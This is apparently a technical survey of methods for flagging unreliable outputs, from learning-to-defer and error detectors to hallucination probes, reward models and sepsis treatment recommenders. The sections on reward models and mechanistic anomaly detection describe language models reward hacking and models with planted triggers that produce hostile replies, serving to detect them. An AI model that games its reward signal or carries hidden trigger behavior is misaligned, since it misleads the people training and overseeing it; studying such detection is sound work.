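| Method | Accuracy of the whole system | Share answered by the classifier | Classifier's accuracy on that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Defer" as an extra label | 96.3% | 52% | 99.2% |
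| Comparison of separate probabilities | 95.1% | 79% | 96.1% |

*Results from Mozannar and Sontag, averaged over ten random splits of the data.*

The system with the extra label was more accurate, but it deferred 48% of images to the worker, compared with 21% for the system with separate probabilities. Training did not penalize deferral, so the comparison does not show which method would be better with the same amount of human work. Using separate probabilities was about as accurate as sending every image to the worker and needed a fifth of the labor.

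On a set of tweets labeled as hate speech, offensive or neither, the two methods were almost tied. With a simulated expert who was less accurate on tweets in African-American English, they scored 92.9% and 92.4%.

This test also showed that deferring to an expert can widen the gap in errors between groups. The researchers measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English than other harmless tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups. When separate probabilities decided whether the classifier or the expert answered, the gap rose to 0.45. The extra-label method did not reduce it significantly. Developers therefore have to check the whole system for such gaps, as well as each part.

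Researchers are still extending the framework, for example in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026).

### Comparisons with plain confidence

Corbière and colleagues compared ConfidNet with the Trust Score and with softmax confidence.

| Images and network | Softmax confidence | Trust Score | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
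| Handwritten digits, simple network | 0.971 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional network | 0.986 | 0.982 | 0.988 |
| House numbers | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.915 | 0.885 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.842 | 0.863 |
| Road scenes, labeled pixel by pixel | 0.844 | 0.683 | 0.850 |

*AUROC for detecting errors, from Corbière and colleagues. On the road scenes, the Trust Score used only a small sample of the pixels, because comparing all of them would have taken too long.*

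ConfidNet was best every time, but its AUROC was only 0.002 to 0.007 higher than that of softmax confidence. The gains look larger when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which rose from 38% to 57% for the simple digit network and from 45% to 50% on CIFAR-10. Part of the improvement did not require training a detector. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and averages the results, also reached an AUROC of 0.921 on CIFAR-10.

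Independent tests have been less favorable. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine scores, including ConfidNet and the Trust Score, on six sets of medical images, ranging from microscope images of kidney cells to chest X-rays and photographs of the retina. None of the more advanced scores consistently beat softmax confidence. In the broader comparison by Jaeger and colleagues, which included ConfidNet, softmax confidence did best overall. The small lead that Corbière and colleagues reported may therefore depend on their networks and datasets.

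The 2025 results of Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier and the 2026 paper on perturbation consistency also favor simple scores, but both cover confidence scores in general and neither is a direct replication of ConfidNet.

Softmax confidence does well even though neural networks are often overconfident. Bernhardt and colleagues explain that a detector only needs to rank answers correctly by their chance of being right. They simulated two models that gave identical answers. One model's confidence equaled its chance of being right, *p*, and the other's was 0.9 + 0.1*p*, so an answer with a 50% chance of being right had a confidence of 95%. The overconfident model's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.45, compared with 0.02 for the other, but both had an AUROC of 0.82. The developer would only need to set a higher confidence threshold for the overconfident model.

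Comparisons are harder to interpret when a method changes the recommender, as joint training does. Jaeger and colleagues point out that such a method also changes which cases are errors. If the method makes the classifier worse by adding mistakes that are easy to detect, the AUROC for detecting errors can rise even though the system as a whole is less reliable. ConfidNet avoids this problem because it doesn't change the classifier's answers.

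### When the extra model is worth having

A developer should test any trained detector against softmax confidence on fresh held-out cases. The detector is more likely to outperform softmax confidence when the recommender is simple, as in the Trust Score's tests on data with few features. A trained detector is also useful when the recommender provides no confidence score. For example, the price formula returns only a price, and a company that buys a model may receive only its answers.

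The detector may also have information that the recommender lacks, such as the number of bedrooms in the apartment example. One objection is that if the bedroom count predicts when the formula's price will be too high, the developer could add it to the formula and remove the error instead of flagging it. Similarly, if a detector reliably shows that some of a two-label classifier's answers have more than a 50% chance of being wrong, the developer could switch those answers to the other label.

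Improving the recommender is usually better when possible. A separate detector makes more sense when the developer cannot change the recommender, or when errors are predictable in size but not in direction. For example, a formula might often be off by $300,000 on penthouses, but too high as often as too low. A warning would help in that case, although no correction based on the same features would.

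### Errors on unfamiliar cases

An error predictor's main weakness is that it learns from cases someone has marked. On a case unlike any of those, it has to extrapolate, as the recommender does, and both can be wrong on the same case. In Li and colleagues' experiment with airplanes, cats and trucks, the classifier's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. A detector that uses those features, like ConfidNet, would treat a dog as a cat. Since the classifier is usually right about cats, the detector would probably give the classifier's answer a low suspicion score.

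One remedy is to give the error predictor a novelty score as an additional input. Lahlou and colleagues added an estimate of the density of the training data around the case and a measure of the recommender's variance. In their tests, an error predictor given only the case did not estimate uncertainty reliably.

Adding these inputs works only if the marked cases include unfamiliar ones. If every marked case has an ordinary density, the detector cannot learn that low density goes with errors. Lahlou and colleagues therefore split the CIFAR-10 training data by class, trained temporary classifiers on some of the classes, and collected their errors on the others, where any confident answer was wrong. This gave the detector examples of errors on new kinds of object without outside data.

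DEUP was then tested on images of house numbers, which were not used to train it. The rank correlation between its predicted uncertainty and the actual error was 0.43, compared with 0.38 for an ensemble of networks. Both methods separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 images equally well, with an AUROC of 0.933. Training DEUP with these extra inputs took about as much computation as training an ensemble of five networks, so it offered no advantage here for novelty detection alone. It predicted errors better than the ensemble, but with a correlation of 0.43, many large errors still receive unremarkable scores.

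## Detectors for the answers of language models

A language model's wrong answers can be as fluent as its right ones. Researchers call a fluent answer a **hallucination** if it is false, or if the documents it is supposed to draw on do not support it. A hallucination detector does the same job as a detector for an image classifier's mistakes, but the idea of an out-of-distribution (OOD) case is much less useful for building a hallucination detector.

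In the image tests, researchers knew what a classifier had trained on, so they could choose photos of something else. A large language model trains on much of the web, and outsiders usually can't inspect the collection. The exact wording of almost any long question is missing from the training text, even though the topic is almost always covered. A question about when a small town built its bridge is ordinary, yet the answer may appear nowhere in that text. Familiar material can also be wrong, because the web repeats popular myths many times. A standard test called TruthfulQA measures how often models repeat them.

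Most detectors for language models therefore look for signs that the answer is wrong and ignore where the question came from. They may look inside the model, compare several answers to the same question, or check the answer against a document.

### Probes on internal activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A **probe** is a small classifier that takes hidden states as input and estimates the chance that the answer is wrong. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) gives the usual linear version:

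chance of error = σ(w · h)

Here *h* is the hidden state at one layer and one token, *w* is a list of weights learned in training, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The probe can flag a case before the model writes anything if *h* comes from the end of the question, or score the finished text if *h* comes from the end of the answer.

A probe is an error predictor, so it must be trained on answers marked right or wrong. Marking a language model's answers is harder than marking a classifier's because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. Developers can let the model answer questions in its own words and have people or another model mark the results. Running ready-made pairs of a true and a false answer through the model and recording the hidden states takes less work, but the probe then learns from text that the model didn't write.

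Probes do very well on ready-made pairs of true and false answers. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of at least 0.997 on HaluEval, a set of general questions, and 0.90 to 0.93 on TruthfulQA. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network changed the AUROC by no more than 0.01. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, tested paired answers on three models with about seven billion parameters each. A linear probe reached 0.952, and none of twelve more elaborate designs clearly beat it. The hidden states of true and false answers differed mainly by a shift in one direction, and removing that direction reduced detection to chance.

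### What the wording gives away

These scores may be weak evidence of how well the detectors find errors in the model's own answers. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detectors on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, using six sets of questions. Four of the sets, including HaluEval and TruthfulQA, put a correct and a false answer in the prompt. A baseline that compared only the wording of the answers, with no access to the model, had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, so a probe could score almost perfectly there just by detecting differences in phrasing.

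The researchers' own probe, DRIFT, uses changes in the hidden state between layers. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval's ready-made answers but only 0.62 on answers the model wrote itself. The table compares DRIFT with several other methods, including SAPLMA, a linear probe from 2023.

| Detector | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| DRIFT | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
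| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Contradictions among ten sampled answers | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Wording alone | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

*AUROC for detecting hallucinations by Llama-3.3-70B, from Hussain and Kantarcioglu.*

The trained probes did best on TruthfulQA and HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields. On HaluBench, both probes averaged 0.88 across twelve open models. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat this as a real signal because HaluBench prompts contain no ready-made answers. But predictions from wording alone scored 0.77, so wording may explain part of the result. The labels also came from an automated judge, which could be biased.

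RAGTruth is closer to the way many companies use language models. The model writes an answer from supplied passages, and experts mark whether the answer is faithful to them. Neither probe did better than guessing. According to the paper's text, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but the results table lists 0.78 for a method that measures how much hidden states vary across ten samples. The 0.78 should be checked before anyone relies on it.

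Probes also transferred badly between sets of questions. In a separate test, DRIFT scored 0.80 when trained and tested on HaluBench, but the same probe scored 0.60 on TruthfulQA and 0.52 on RAGTruth. When trained on RAGTruth and tested on HaluBench, DRIFT scored 0.31, which means it usually gave right answers a higher risk of error than wrong ones. A developer therefore needs marked answers from the task the model will perform, and needs to retest the probe when the task changes.

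All of these experiments used open models because a probe needs access to hidden states. The largest model had 72 billion parameters. A company can probe its own proprietary model, but its customers usually don't have the access to do so.

### Semantic entropy

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so asking the same question several times can produce different answers. **Semantic entropy** measures how much these answers differ in meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues presented it as a hallucination detector in *Nature* in 2024. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes the detector as highly competitive with other methods but computationally demanding.

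Suppose someone asks a model ten times what year a bridge opened. Some answers give only the year and others are full sentences. An entailment model, which decides whether one statement follows from another, puts two answers in the same group if each follows from the other. "1932" and "The bridge opened in 1932" go together, but "It opened in the 1930s" gets its own group, because the exact year does not follow from it.

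| Meaning | Number of answers | Share *p* | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened in 1932 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Opened in 1930 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Opened in 1923 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

*Illustrative figures.*

The semantic entropy is the sum of the last column, or 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.30 if each meant something different. Without the grouping, ten differently worded answers that all gave 1932 would also get 2.30.

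A long answer may contain one false claim among many true ones, so a single score for the whole answer isn't much use. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts the method to individual claims. It samples 25 more responses to the same prompt and uses an entailment model to sort them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither. If 20 support it, 3 do neither and 2 contradict it, the entropy is 0.64. Oddly, the formula would give a claim contradicted by all 25 responses a 0, the same as one that all 25 supported.

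The more serious limitation is that a model can be consistently wrong. If it has learned that the bridge opened in 1923, it may give that answer every time. Hussain and Kantarcioglu saw a related effect in hidden states. On TruthfulQA, their detector based on variation across samples had an AUROC of 0.27, and they suggest that the model repeated myths with little variation. Reversing the score would have given 0.73, but to do that, a developer would have to know in advance that the questions were about myths.

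In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) trace some failures to using probabilities after softmax. Their method uses the raw outputs instead, as the energy score for image classifiers does. They report significantly better detection on several benchmarks.

### Estimates from a single answer

Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* reduces this computation with a Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy that needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance.

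*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes a detector that needs no extra samples once it is in use. Developers sample many answers to each training question, compute their semantic entropy, and train a linear probe to predict it from one hidden state. The training target is how much the answers disagree, so nobody has to mark them right or wrong. In the original tests, these probes worked better on new tasks than probes trained on right and wrong answers, but methods that needed ten times as much computation worked better still.

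Hussain and Kantarcioglu had less success with semantic entropy probes, which scored 0.52 on TruthfulQA, 0.67 on HaluBench and 0.49 on RAGTruth. SAPLMA did better, possibly because they trained and tested it on the same kind of questions, which favors a probe that learns from labeled answers. That doesn't explain why the semantic entropy probes often scored close to chance.

Another approach uses the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) computes the entropy of these probabilities at each token. Its score combines the average entropy over the answer with the highest value, so that one very uncertain word still affects the score of a long answer. The method doesn't need hidden states, so it can work with a model behind an API that provides these probabilities.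 On eight sets of questions and ten models, its performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of methods that sample several answers.

That result compares the method only with other methods. In the tests by Hussain and Kantarcioglu, sampling ten answers did about as well as guessing, so a method that matched it there would also have been close to guessing.

### Checking an answer against sources

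A second language model can also check an answer against documents. The basic method is to split the answer into claims, find the relevant passage for each and estimate the chance that the passage supports it. Suppose the estimates for an answer's three claims are 0.97, 0.94 and 0.20. The average is 0.70, which might pass even though the third claim is probably unsupported, so it is safer to score the answer by its lowest estimate.

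The checker doesn't need access to the model that wrote the answer, but it tests whether the documents support a claim, not whether the claim is true. It would pass a false statement copied from a bad document and flag a true statement that the documents don't mention. Flagging that true statement is correct in a summary of a contract, but may be a false alarm in an answer to a general question.

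Models that compare answers can be bad at picking the better one. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) tested models on pairs of responses to the same material. One response in each pair was better, for example because it was more faithful, was more complete, or rightly declined to answer. Most open models and specialist scoring models did only slightly better than the 50% expected from choosing at random. Many favored shorter responses. They also often preferred an attempted answer to a refusal when the material was insufficient, a case that a source checker should flag.

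Training on examples of better and worse responses improved most of the results, and a model with eight billion parameters did best. In these tests, the models chose between two responses, so the results are only indirect evidence about checkers that examine one claim at a time.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) proposes combining source checking with probing. It applies probes to the hidden states of a separate observer model, so the detector does not depend on which model wrote the answer.

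### Trust The Typical

A detector can also model typical use and flag anything that departs from it. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to harmful prompts and outputs. Its method, T3, trains only on safe prompts, about 40,000 of them from three public collections of instructions and conversations. Most safety filters train on examples of harm, so new kinds of attack may get past them.

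T3 uses three existing models to convert each prompt into lists of numbers, called embeddings, in which texts with similar meanings are close together. For each embedding model, it computes four features:

- whether the new prompt falls within the neighborhood of any safe prompt
- how many safe prompts' neighborhoods it falls within
- what share of the safe prompts fall within its own neighborhood
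- whether any safe prompt does

Each neighborhood is just large enough to include a fixed number of nearest neighbors. A density model or a one-class classifier fitted to safe prompts then computes the suspicion score from the twelve resulting features.

The following table compares T3 with Perspective API, a commercial service, and PolyGuard, a specialized safety model.

| Harmful text | T3 | Perspective API | PolyGuard |
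|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 2.0% | 51.7% | 53.2% |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 3.5% | 10.7% | 22.2% |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 54.5% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 17.3% | 95.6% | 66.5% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 58.5% | 95.0% | 64.5% |
| XSTest (harmful requests) | 87.6% | 73.8% | 87.1% |

*False-alarm rates at 95% detection, from Ganguly and colleagues. The T3 column uses the one-class classifier.*

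T3 was much better than the others on some sets, but the paper overstates the difference. It claims a 37-fold reduction in false alarms on OffensEval over the best alternative, but the comparison is with DuoGuard, which had a false-alarm rate of 75.2%. Perspective API had a lower rate, and the reduction relative to that is about 26-fold. On Davidson, the reduction is about threefold. On HarmBench and XSTest, T3 would flag most safe prompts, so it would be unusable at that threshold.

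T3 could get a low false-alarm rate in these tests partly by recognizing the kind of text. The safe prompts always came from the same collections as T3's training data, while the harmful text came from other datasets. One of these, OffensEval, consists of social media posts, and even polite posts differ from instructions to a chatbot. Jaeger and colleagues made a similar objection to image tests.

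A test with safe and harmful text from the same source supports this concern. Ganguly and colleagues used pairs of responses and treated the one people preferred in each pair as safe. Every method they tested had an AUROC of about 0.5. They blame the data, since even the preferred responses contained a lot of toxic language and the two responses in a pair were often nearly identical. That is a fair explanation, but it means that a developer has to collect safe examples carefully before the method can work.

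Other results are more encouraging. OR-Bench tests for needless refusals, using safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. The two versions of T3 had false-alarm rates of 22% and 25% on this test, lower than PolyGuard's 53% but higher than the 15% of LlamaGuard, another safety model. T3 also detected attacks that disguise harmful requests as study questions, with an AUROC of 0.98 and a false-alarm rate of 4.4%.

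The method is fast enough to run while a model is writing. Checking the text every 20 tokens added 1.5% to the running time for 500 prompts and 6% for 5,000. However, two of the four features depend on the other prompts in the test, which determine the size of the new prompt's neighborhood. The same prompt could therefore get a different score when tested alongside different prompts, which makes it harder to set a fixed threshold.

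T3 is designed to detect harmful use and offers little protection against ordinary errors. A polite question about when a bridge opened is typical, even if the model cannot answer it correctly.

### Answers that a reward model cannot judge

A **reward model** scores a language model's answers during training, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is itself a recommender, because the training procedure acts on its scores. Developers usually train it on people's choices between pairs of answers. As training changes the language model, its answers become less like the ones the reward model learned from. The language model may then get high scores for answers that people would dislike, which is called reward hacking.

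*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) found that unfamiliar answers reduced a reward model's accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts did, and were generally easier to detect. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) measured accuracy on unfamiliar answers during training, using another reward model to judge which answer was better. When its method classed at least one answer in a pair as unfamiliar, the reward model picked the better answer only 58% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The share of unfamiliar answers grew as training continued.

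One way to flag untrustworthy answers is to train several reward models and measure how much their scores disagree. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) does this with the standard deviation of the scores. If three models give one answer 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 and another answer −1, 2 and 5, both answers average 2. But the standard deviations are about 0.1 and 2.4, so the second answer's average deserves much less trust.

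*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses the Mahalanobis distance instead. The method trains the reward model to compress each answer into features that matter for people's preferences. It then measures how far a new answer's features lie from those of answers the language model gave before it was trained on rewards. It flags answers beyond a distance that about 1% of ordinary answers would exceed if the features followed a normal distribution.

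A much higher share of flagged answers suggests that training is going wrong, so a developer can use this share to decide when to stop. In experiments with four language models and 15 datasets, answers that showed reward hacking consistently appeared as outliers, while normal answers stayed close to the earlier ones. GPT-4 labeled which answers were hacked, so the finding depends partly on the accuracy of its labels. A new and better style of answer could also be an outlier.

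*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) builds the detector into the reward model. The model outputs a score and a label for whether the case belongs to a category where its scores are reliable, so developers can discard scores for cases outside those categories. When trained with artificial examples of unfamiliar cases, the model detected unfamiliar cases about as accurately as an ideal version did.

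### Mechanistic anomaly detection

A model can produce an ordinary-looking answer in an unusual way. **Mechanistic anomaly detection** aims to flag such answers from the model's internal processing, without researchers having to fully understand that processing.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained each of two models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, which included Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another group, which included Bob. They fitted detectors to easy questions with four names from Alice's group and tested them on harder questions with new names from both groups.

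Detection based on the Mahalanobis distance between hidden states had an average AUROC of 0.82 for Mistral 7B and 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B. Performance varied widely between tasks. The best detector for each model reached 1.00 on addition, subtraction and multiplication. Detectors for Llama averaged only 0.49 on questions about city populations and 0.53 on questions about the sentiment of a text, although the model had learned both behaviors. No detector worked well on every task, and methods that used hidden states tended to fail on the same tasks.

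The detectors worked about as well when the two behaviors led to the same answer, with an average AUROC of 0.83 for Mistral, so they were responding to more than wrong answers. In an earlier version of the test, every normal prompt used the name Alice and every quirky one used Bob. Detection was usually easier in that version, probably because the detectors were picking up the names themselves, much as probes on HaluEval may pick up wording.

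*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a method that checks an answer by changing the model's parameters instead of examining its hidden states. The method makes many small random changes and records how each one affects the probability of the answer. It does the same for trusted examples, on which the model is known to work normally. If the answer relies on the same mechanisms as the trusted examples, the changes should affect both in similar ways, so a low average correlation between the effects is suspicious.

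They tested it on language models with planted behaviors, in which a trigger in the prompt produced a fixed hostile reply.

| Planted behavior | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four hidden-state methods | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger, fully trained | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Trigger that depends on the meaning of the prompt | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Hidden states trained to look normal | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

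*AUROC on Gemma 2-2B, from Keenan and colleagues.*

These results are very good, and those for a simple trigger on Llama 3.1 8B were almost the same. But anyone reading the planted reply would notice that it was strange, so the test doesn't show how well the method detects unusual processing behind ordinary answers. In a further experiment on quirky models, Keenan and colleagues found that the method separated cases both by the words generated and by the mechanism behind them. This evidence is more relevant, though they describe their findings beyond planted triggers as preliminary.

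The method also requires trusted examples and far more computation than a single pass through the model. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a hidden-state detector that needs little computation on every case, then running theirs on the ones it flags. The first detector would need a low threshold, because the second would not be run on any cases the first missed.

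## Recommended actions with too little data behind them

Suppose a patient is typical of those in a hospital's records, but the hospital's recommender proposes a dose that doctors almost never gave to such patients. A detector that checks only whether the patient is unusual won't flag the recommendation. To catch it, a detector has to measure the recommendation's **support**, which is the amount of past data in which similar patients received that dose.

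### Counting similar cases

In a hypothetical example, 4,000 past patients at a hospital resemble the new one. Of these, 2,000 received the usual dose and 400 died, a death rate of 20% with a 95% confidence interval of 18% to 22%. Only 12 received the recommended dose, and 3 died. Their death rate is 25%, but the interval runs from about 5% to 57%, so the recommended dose could be much better or much worse than the usual one.

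When hospitals record dozens of measurements per patient, almost no two patients match exactly. Developers can instead train a **model of past decisions**, a classifier that takes a patient's features and estimates how likely doctors were to choose each treatment. The detector then computes:

support ≈ number of similar patients × estimated share who received the recommended treatment

Here, 4,000 × 0.3% gives 12. The detector flags the recommendation if the result is below a minimum, which depends on the precision needed. For example, estimating a death rate near 20% to within five percentage points takes about 250 patients.

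Low support is especially dangerous when the recommender picks whichever treatment has the best estimated result. Suppose ten rare doses have 12 past patients each, and every dose, including the usual one, has a true death rate of 20%. Each rare dose has a 7% chance of showing no deaths, so there is about a 51% chance that at least one of the ten shows none. A recommender that compared raw death rates would prefer that dose to the usual one.

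The count also depends on what "similar" means. A broad definition includes plenty of patients, but some may differ from the new patient in ways that matter. The data can also mislead when the count is large. If doctors gave a dose mainly to patients who looked strong, and nobody recorded how patients looked, the dose will seem better than it is, however many patients received it.

### Overlap, and why a share is not a count

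Researchers who estimate cause and effect from records call this requirement **overlap** or **positivity**. For a treatment that a patient either receives or does not, it is:

η < share of similar patients who were treated < 1 − η

The share is called the propensity score, and η is a small number, sometimes set to 0.1 as a rule of thumb. Researchers commonly "trim" their data by removing cases outside these limits. Jesson, Shalit and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Causal-Effect Inference Failure with Uncertainty-Aware Models*, point out that when the estimates guide individual treatment, trimming a patient means giving that patient no recommendation.

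They also show that the propensity score can be a poor guide to which recommendations to withhold. They built an artificial dataset from handwritten digits, in which each image stands for a patient and the digit determines how treatment works.

| Digit | Images | Treated | Untreated | Share treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 11% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 100% |
| Each other digit | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 50% |

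*Expected numbers in a set of 18,000 images, calculated from the proportions in Jesson and colleagues.*

A low share of the nines are treated, but they still include twice as many treated cases as most other digits, so the effect of treatment is easiest to estimate for nines. A typical trimming rule would correctly reject the twos but also start rejecting nines. The researchers found that such a rule can do worse than withholding recommendations at random.

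Their alternative uses one neural network to predict the outcome with treatment and another to predict it without. It runs both networks many times with random parts switched off and measures how much the difference between their predictions varies. This difference varies most where either network had little training data, and the system withholds the recommendation if the variation exceeds a threshold.

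In one test, they trained models only on children of married mothers and tested them on all children. When the system withheld half its recommendations, one model's typical error in the estimated effect was 1.3 if this method chose which to withhold, compared with 2.3 if propensity scores or random choice did. The method had the lowest error for all six kinds of model on all three benchmarks. However, the outcomes in this test were partly simulated, because real records never include what would have happened to the same child under the other treatment. Repeated runs can also agree on a wrong answer, a problem Lahlou and colleagues warned about in ensembles.

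Jesson and colleagues treat missing overlap as an out-of-distribution problem. An ordinary patient is out of distribution for the network that predicts outcomes under treatment if its training data included few similar treated patients. Developers who train a detector on outliers usually have to guess what future outliers will look like, but here they know the outliers will be the same patients paired with the treatment they did not receive. The researchers used these pairs to train one of their models to report high uncertainty.

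### Rules that describe where the data is sufficient

Flagging one patient doesn't show a hospital which other patients have the same problem. *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (Oberst, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) therefore describes the region of overlap with short rules about features such as age and type of surgery. Its algorithm, OverRule, first finds rules that enclose nearly all the recorded patients and then, within that group, finds rules for those who had a reasonable chance of receiving each treatment.

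The first step is needed because a model of past decisions returns a probability for anyone, even people unlike any in the records. In a demonstration with two species of iris, an older method without this step placed flowers of a third species inside the region of overlap.

Oberst and colleagues applied OverRule to insurance records of opioid prescriptions after surgery, comparing high doses with lower ones. The rules covered only 27% of patients, so by this measure the records give little basis for comparing the two doses in the rest. The rules summarize a more complicated model of which patients can be compared. They matched that model with a balanced accuracy of 90%, the average of their accuracy for patients it included and patients it excluded. This agreement doesn't show that the model was right. In a separate dataset on job training, where an experiment had established who should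 be included, the rules reached 88% and the model they summarized reached 96%.

Two surgeons and a medical student reviewed the opioid rules and found them easy to interpret. They were surprised that one rule divided heart patients by whether they had also had urinary surgery. The split arose partly because hospitals bill catheters as urinary procedures. The reviewers had trouble with a version that described patients outside the region, because it was full of double negatives.

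Oberst and colleagues also adapt the definition to check a recommender or any other fixed policy. In this version, only the recommended treatment needs enough past cases. Those cases are enough to estimate how patients would do under the policy, but a claim that the policy is better than an alternative also requires data on the alternative.

### Restricting a system that plans several steps

Some recommenders advise a series of actions, such as a new dose every few hours. Developers can train them with **reinforcement learning**, in which a system learns which actions lead to high rewards. If it would be unsafe to let the system experiment, they train it on recorded decisions. A common method, Q-learning, estimates the value of action *a* in state *s* as the average of:

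Q(s, a) = reward + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) for any next action a′

Here *s′* is the next state, and *γ* is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The highest value may belong to an action that nobody tried. Suppose the actions tried in the next state are worth 50 and 60, and the system wrongly estimates that an untried one is worth 90. The system then uses the 90 to calculate the value of the earlier action.

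*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) uses the term **extrapolation error** for misjudging the value of actions that have too little data behind them. A system that can act would try an overrated action and correct its estimate, but a system limited to records cannot. In one experiment with a simulated robot, two systems learned from the same data, but only the first had chosen the actions that produced it. The second did much worse in every trial. A system that learned from an expert's records soon began choosing actions the expert had not taken, and failed.

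Their remedy, Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), uses a model of past behavior to propose actions and considers only those and small variations on them. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, give a simpler version for a fixed list of actions. It keeps an action if:

estimated share of past decisions ÷ share for the most common action > τ

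Suppose doctors chose four doses 50%, 30%, 16% and 4% of the time. With *τ* set to 0.3, the system would consider the first three and drop the fourth, whose ratio is 0.08. Setting *τ* to 0 gives ordinary Q-learning, and setting it to 1 makes the system imitate past decisions.

On Atari video games, with 10 million recorded steps from one partly trained player, this version beat the other methods tested. It matched or exceeded the recorded player with that player's random moves removed, so the researchers compare it to a strong imitator. But the rule relies on shares, so, like trimming, it can drop a dose that thousands of patients received and keep one that two out of five patients received.

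BCQ builds the check into the recommender. A separate detector could use the same model of past decisions to flag finished recommendations, but it would miss one kind of error. A common first dose may look best only because the recommender would follow it with an untried second dose. The detector would flag only the second dose, after the patient had already received the first.

### The AI Clinician

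Sepsis is a life-threatening failure of the organs during an infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, but they disagree about the best doses. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes the AI Clinician, a system that learned to recommend doses by applying reinforcement learning to hospital records. It assigns each four-hour period of a patient's record to one of 750 states and selects one of 25 treatments. It was trained to maximize the patient's chance of surviving for 90 days.

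The researchers reported that the AI Clinician's choices had a higher estimated value than doctors' choices, and that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations. They got both results without treating anyone with the system. Patients whose doses matched may also have differed from the others in ways the records do not show.

*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), a reply to critics, explains that the system guards against recommendations with too little data by choosing only treatments that doctors used relatively often. Doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, and 5% of the time or less in the other 237, almost a third.

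Even 5% may be very few cases. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports 17,083 training patients, and the reply gives an average of 14.4 four-hour periods per patient. That is about 330 periods per state, so 5% is only about 16 periods, and several of those could come from the same patient.

The main dispute was about how to evaluate the system. The researchers used importance sampling, which evaluates a policy using the parts of past cases in which doctors acted as the policy would. *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter et al., 2019) found that under this method, a policy of giving no drugs usually scored better than the doctors. The reply explains that the method evaluates the no-drug policy only on patients who received no drugs, and these patients are the healthiest.

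Jeter and colleagues argued that the same bias favored the AI Clinician. Komorowski and colleagues objected that the critics had used a different model and only 5,366 patients. They also answered that their system recommends more vasopressors than doctors give on average, which is the opposite of what a bias toward untreated patients would produce. This is a good answer to the charge that the system favors doing nothing, but it doesn't show that enough patients received the recommended treatment. Komorowski and colleagues accept that little can be inferred where the system and the doctors disagree.

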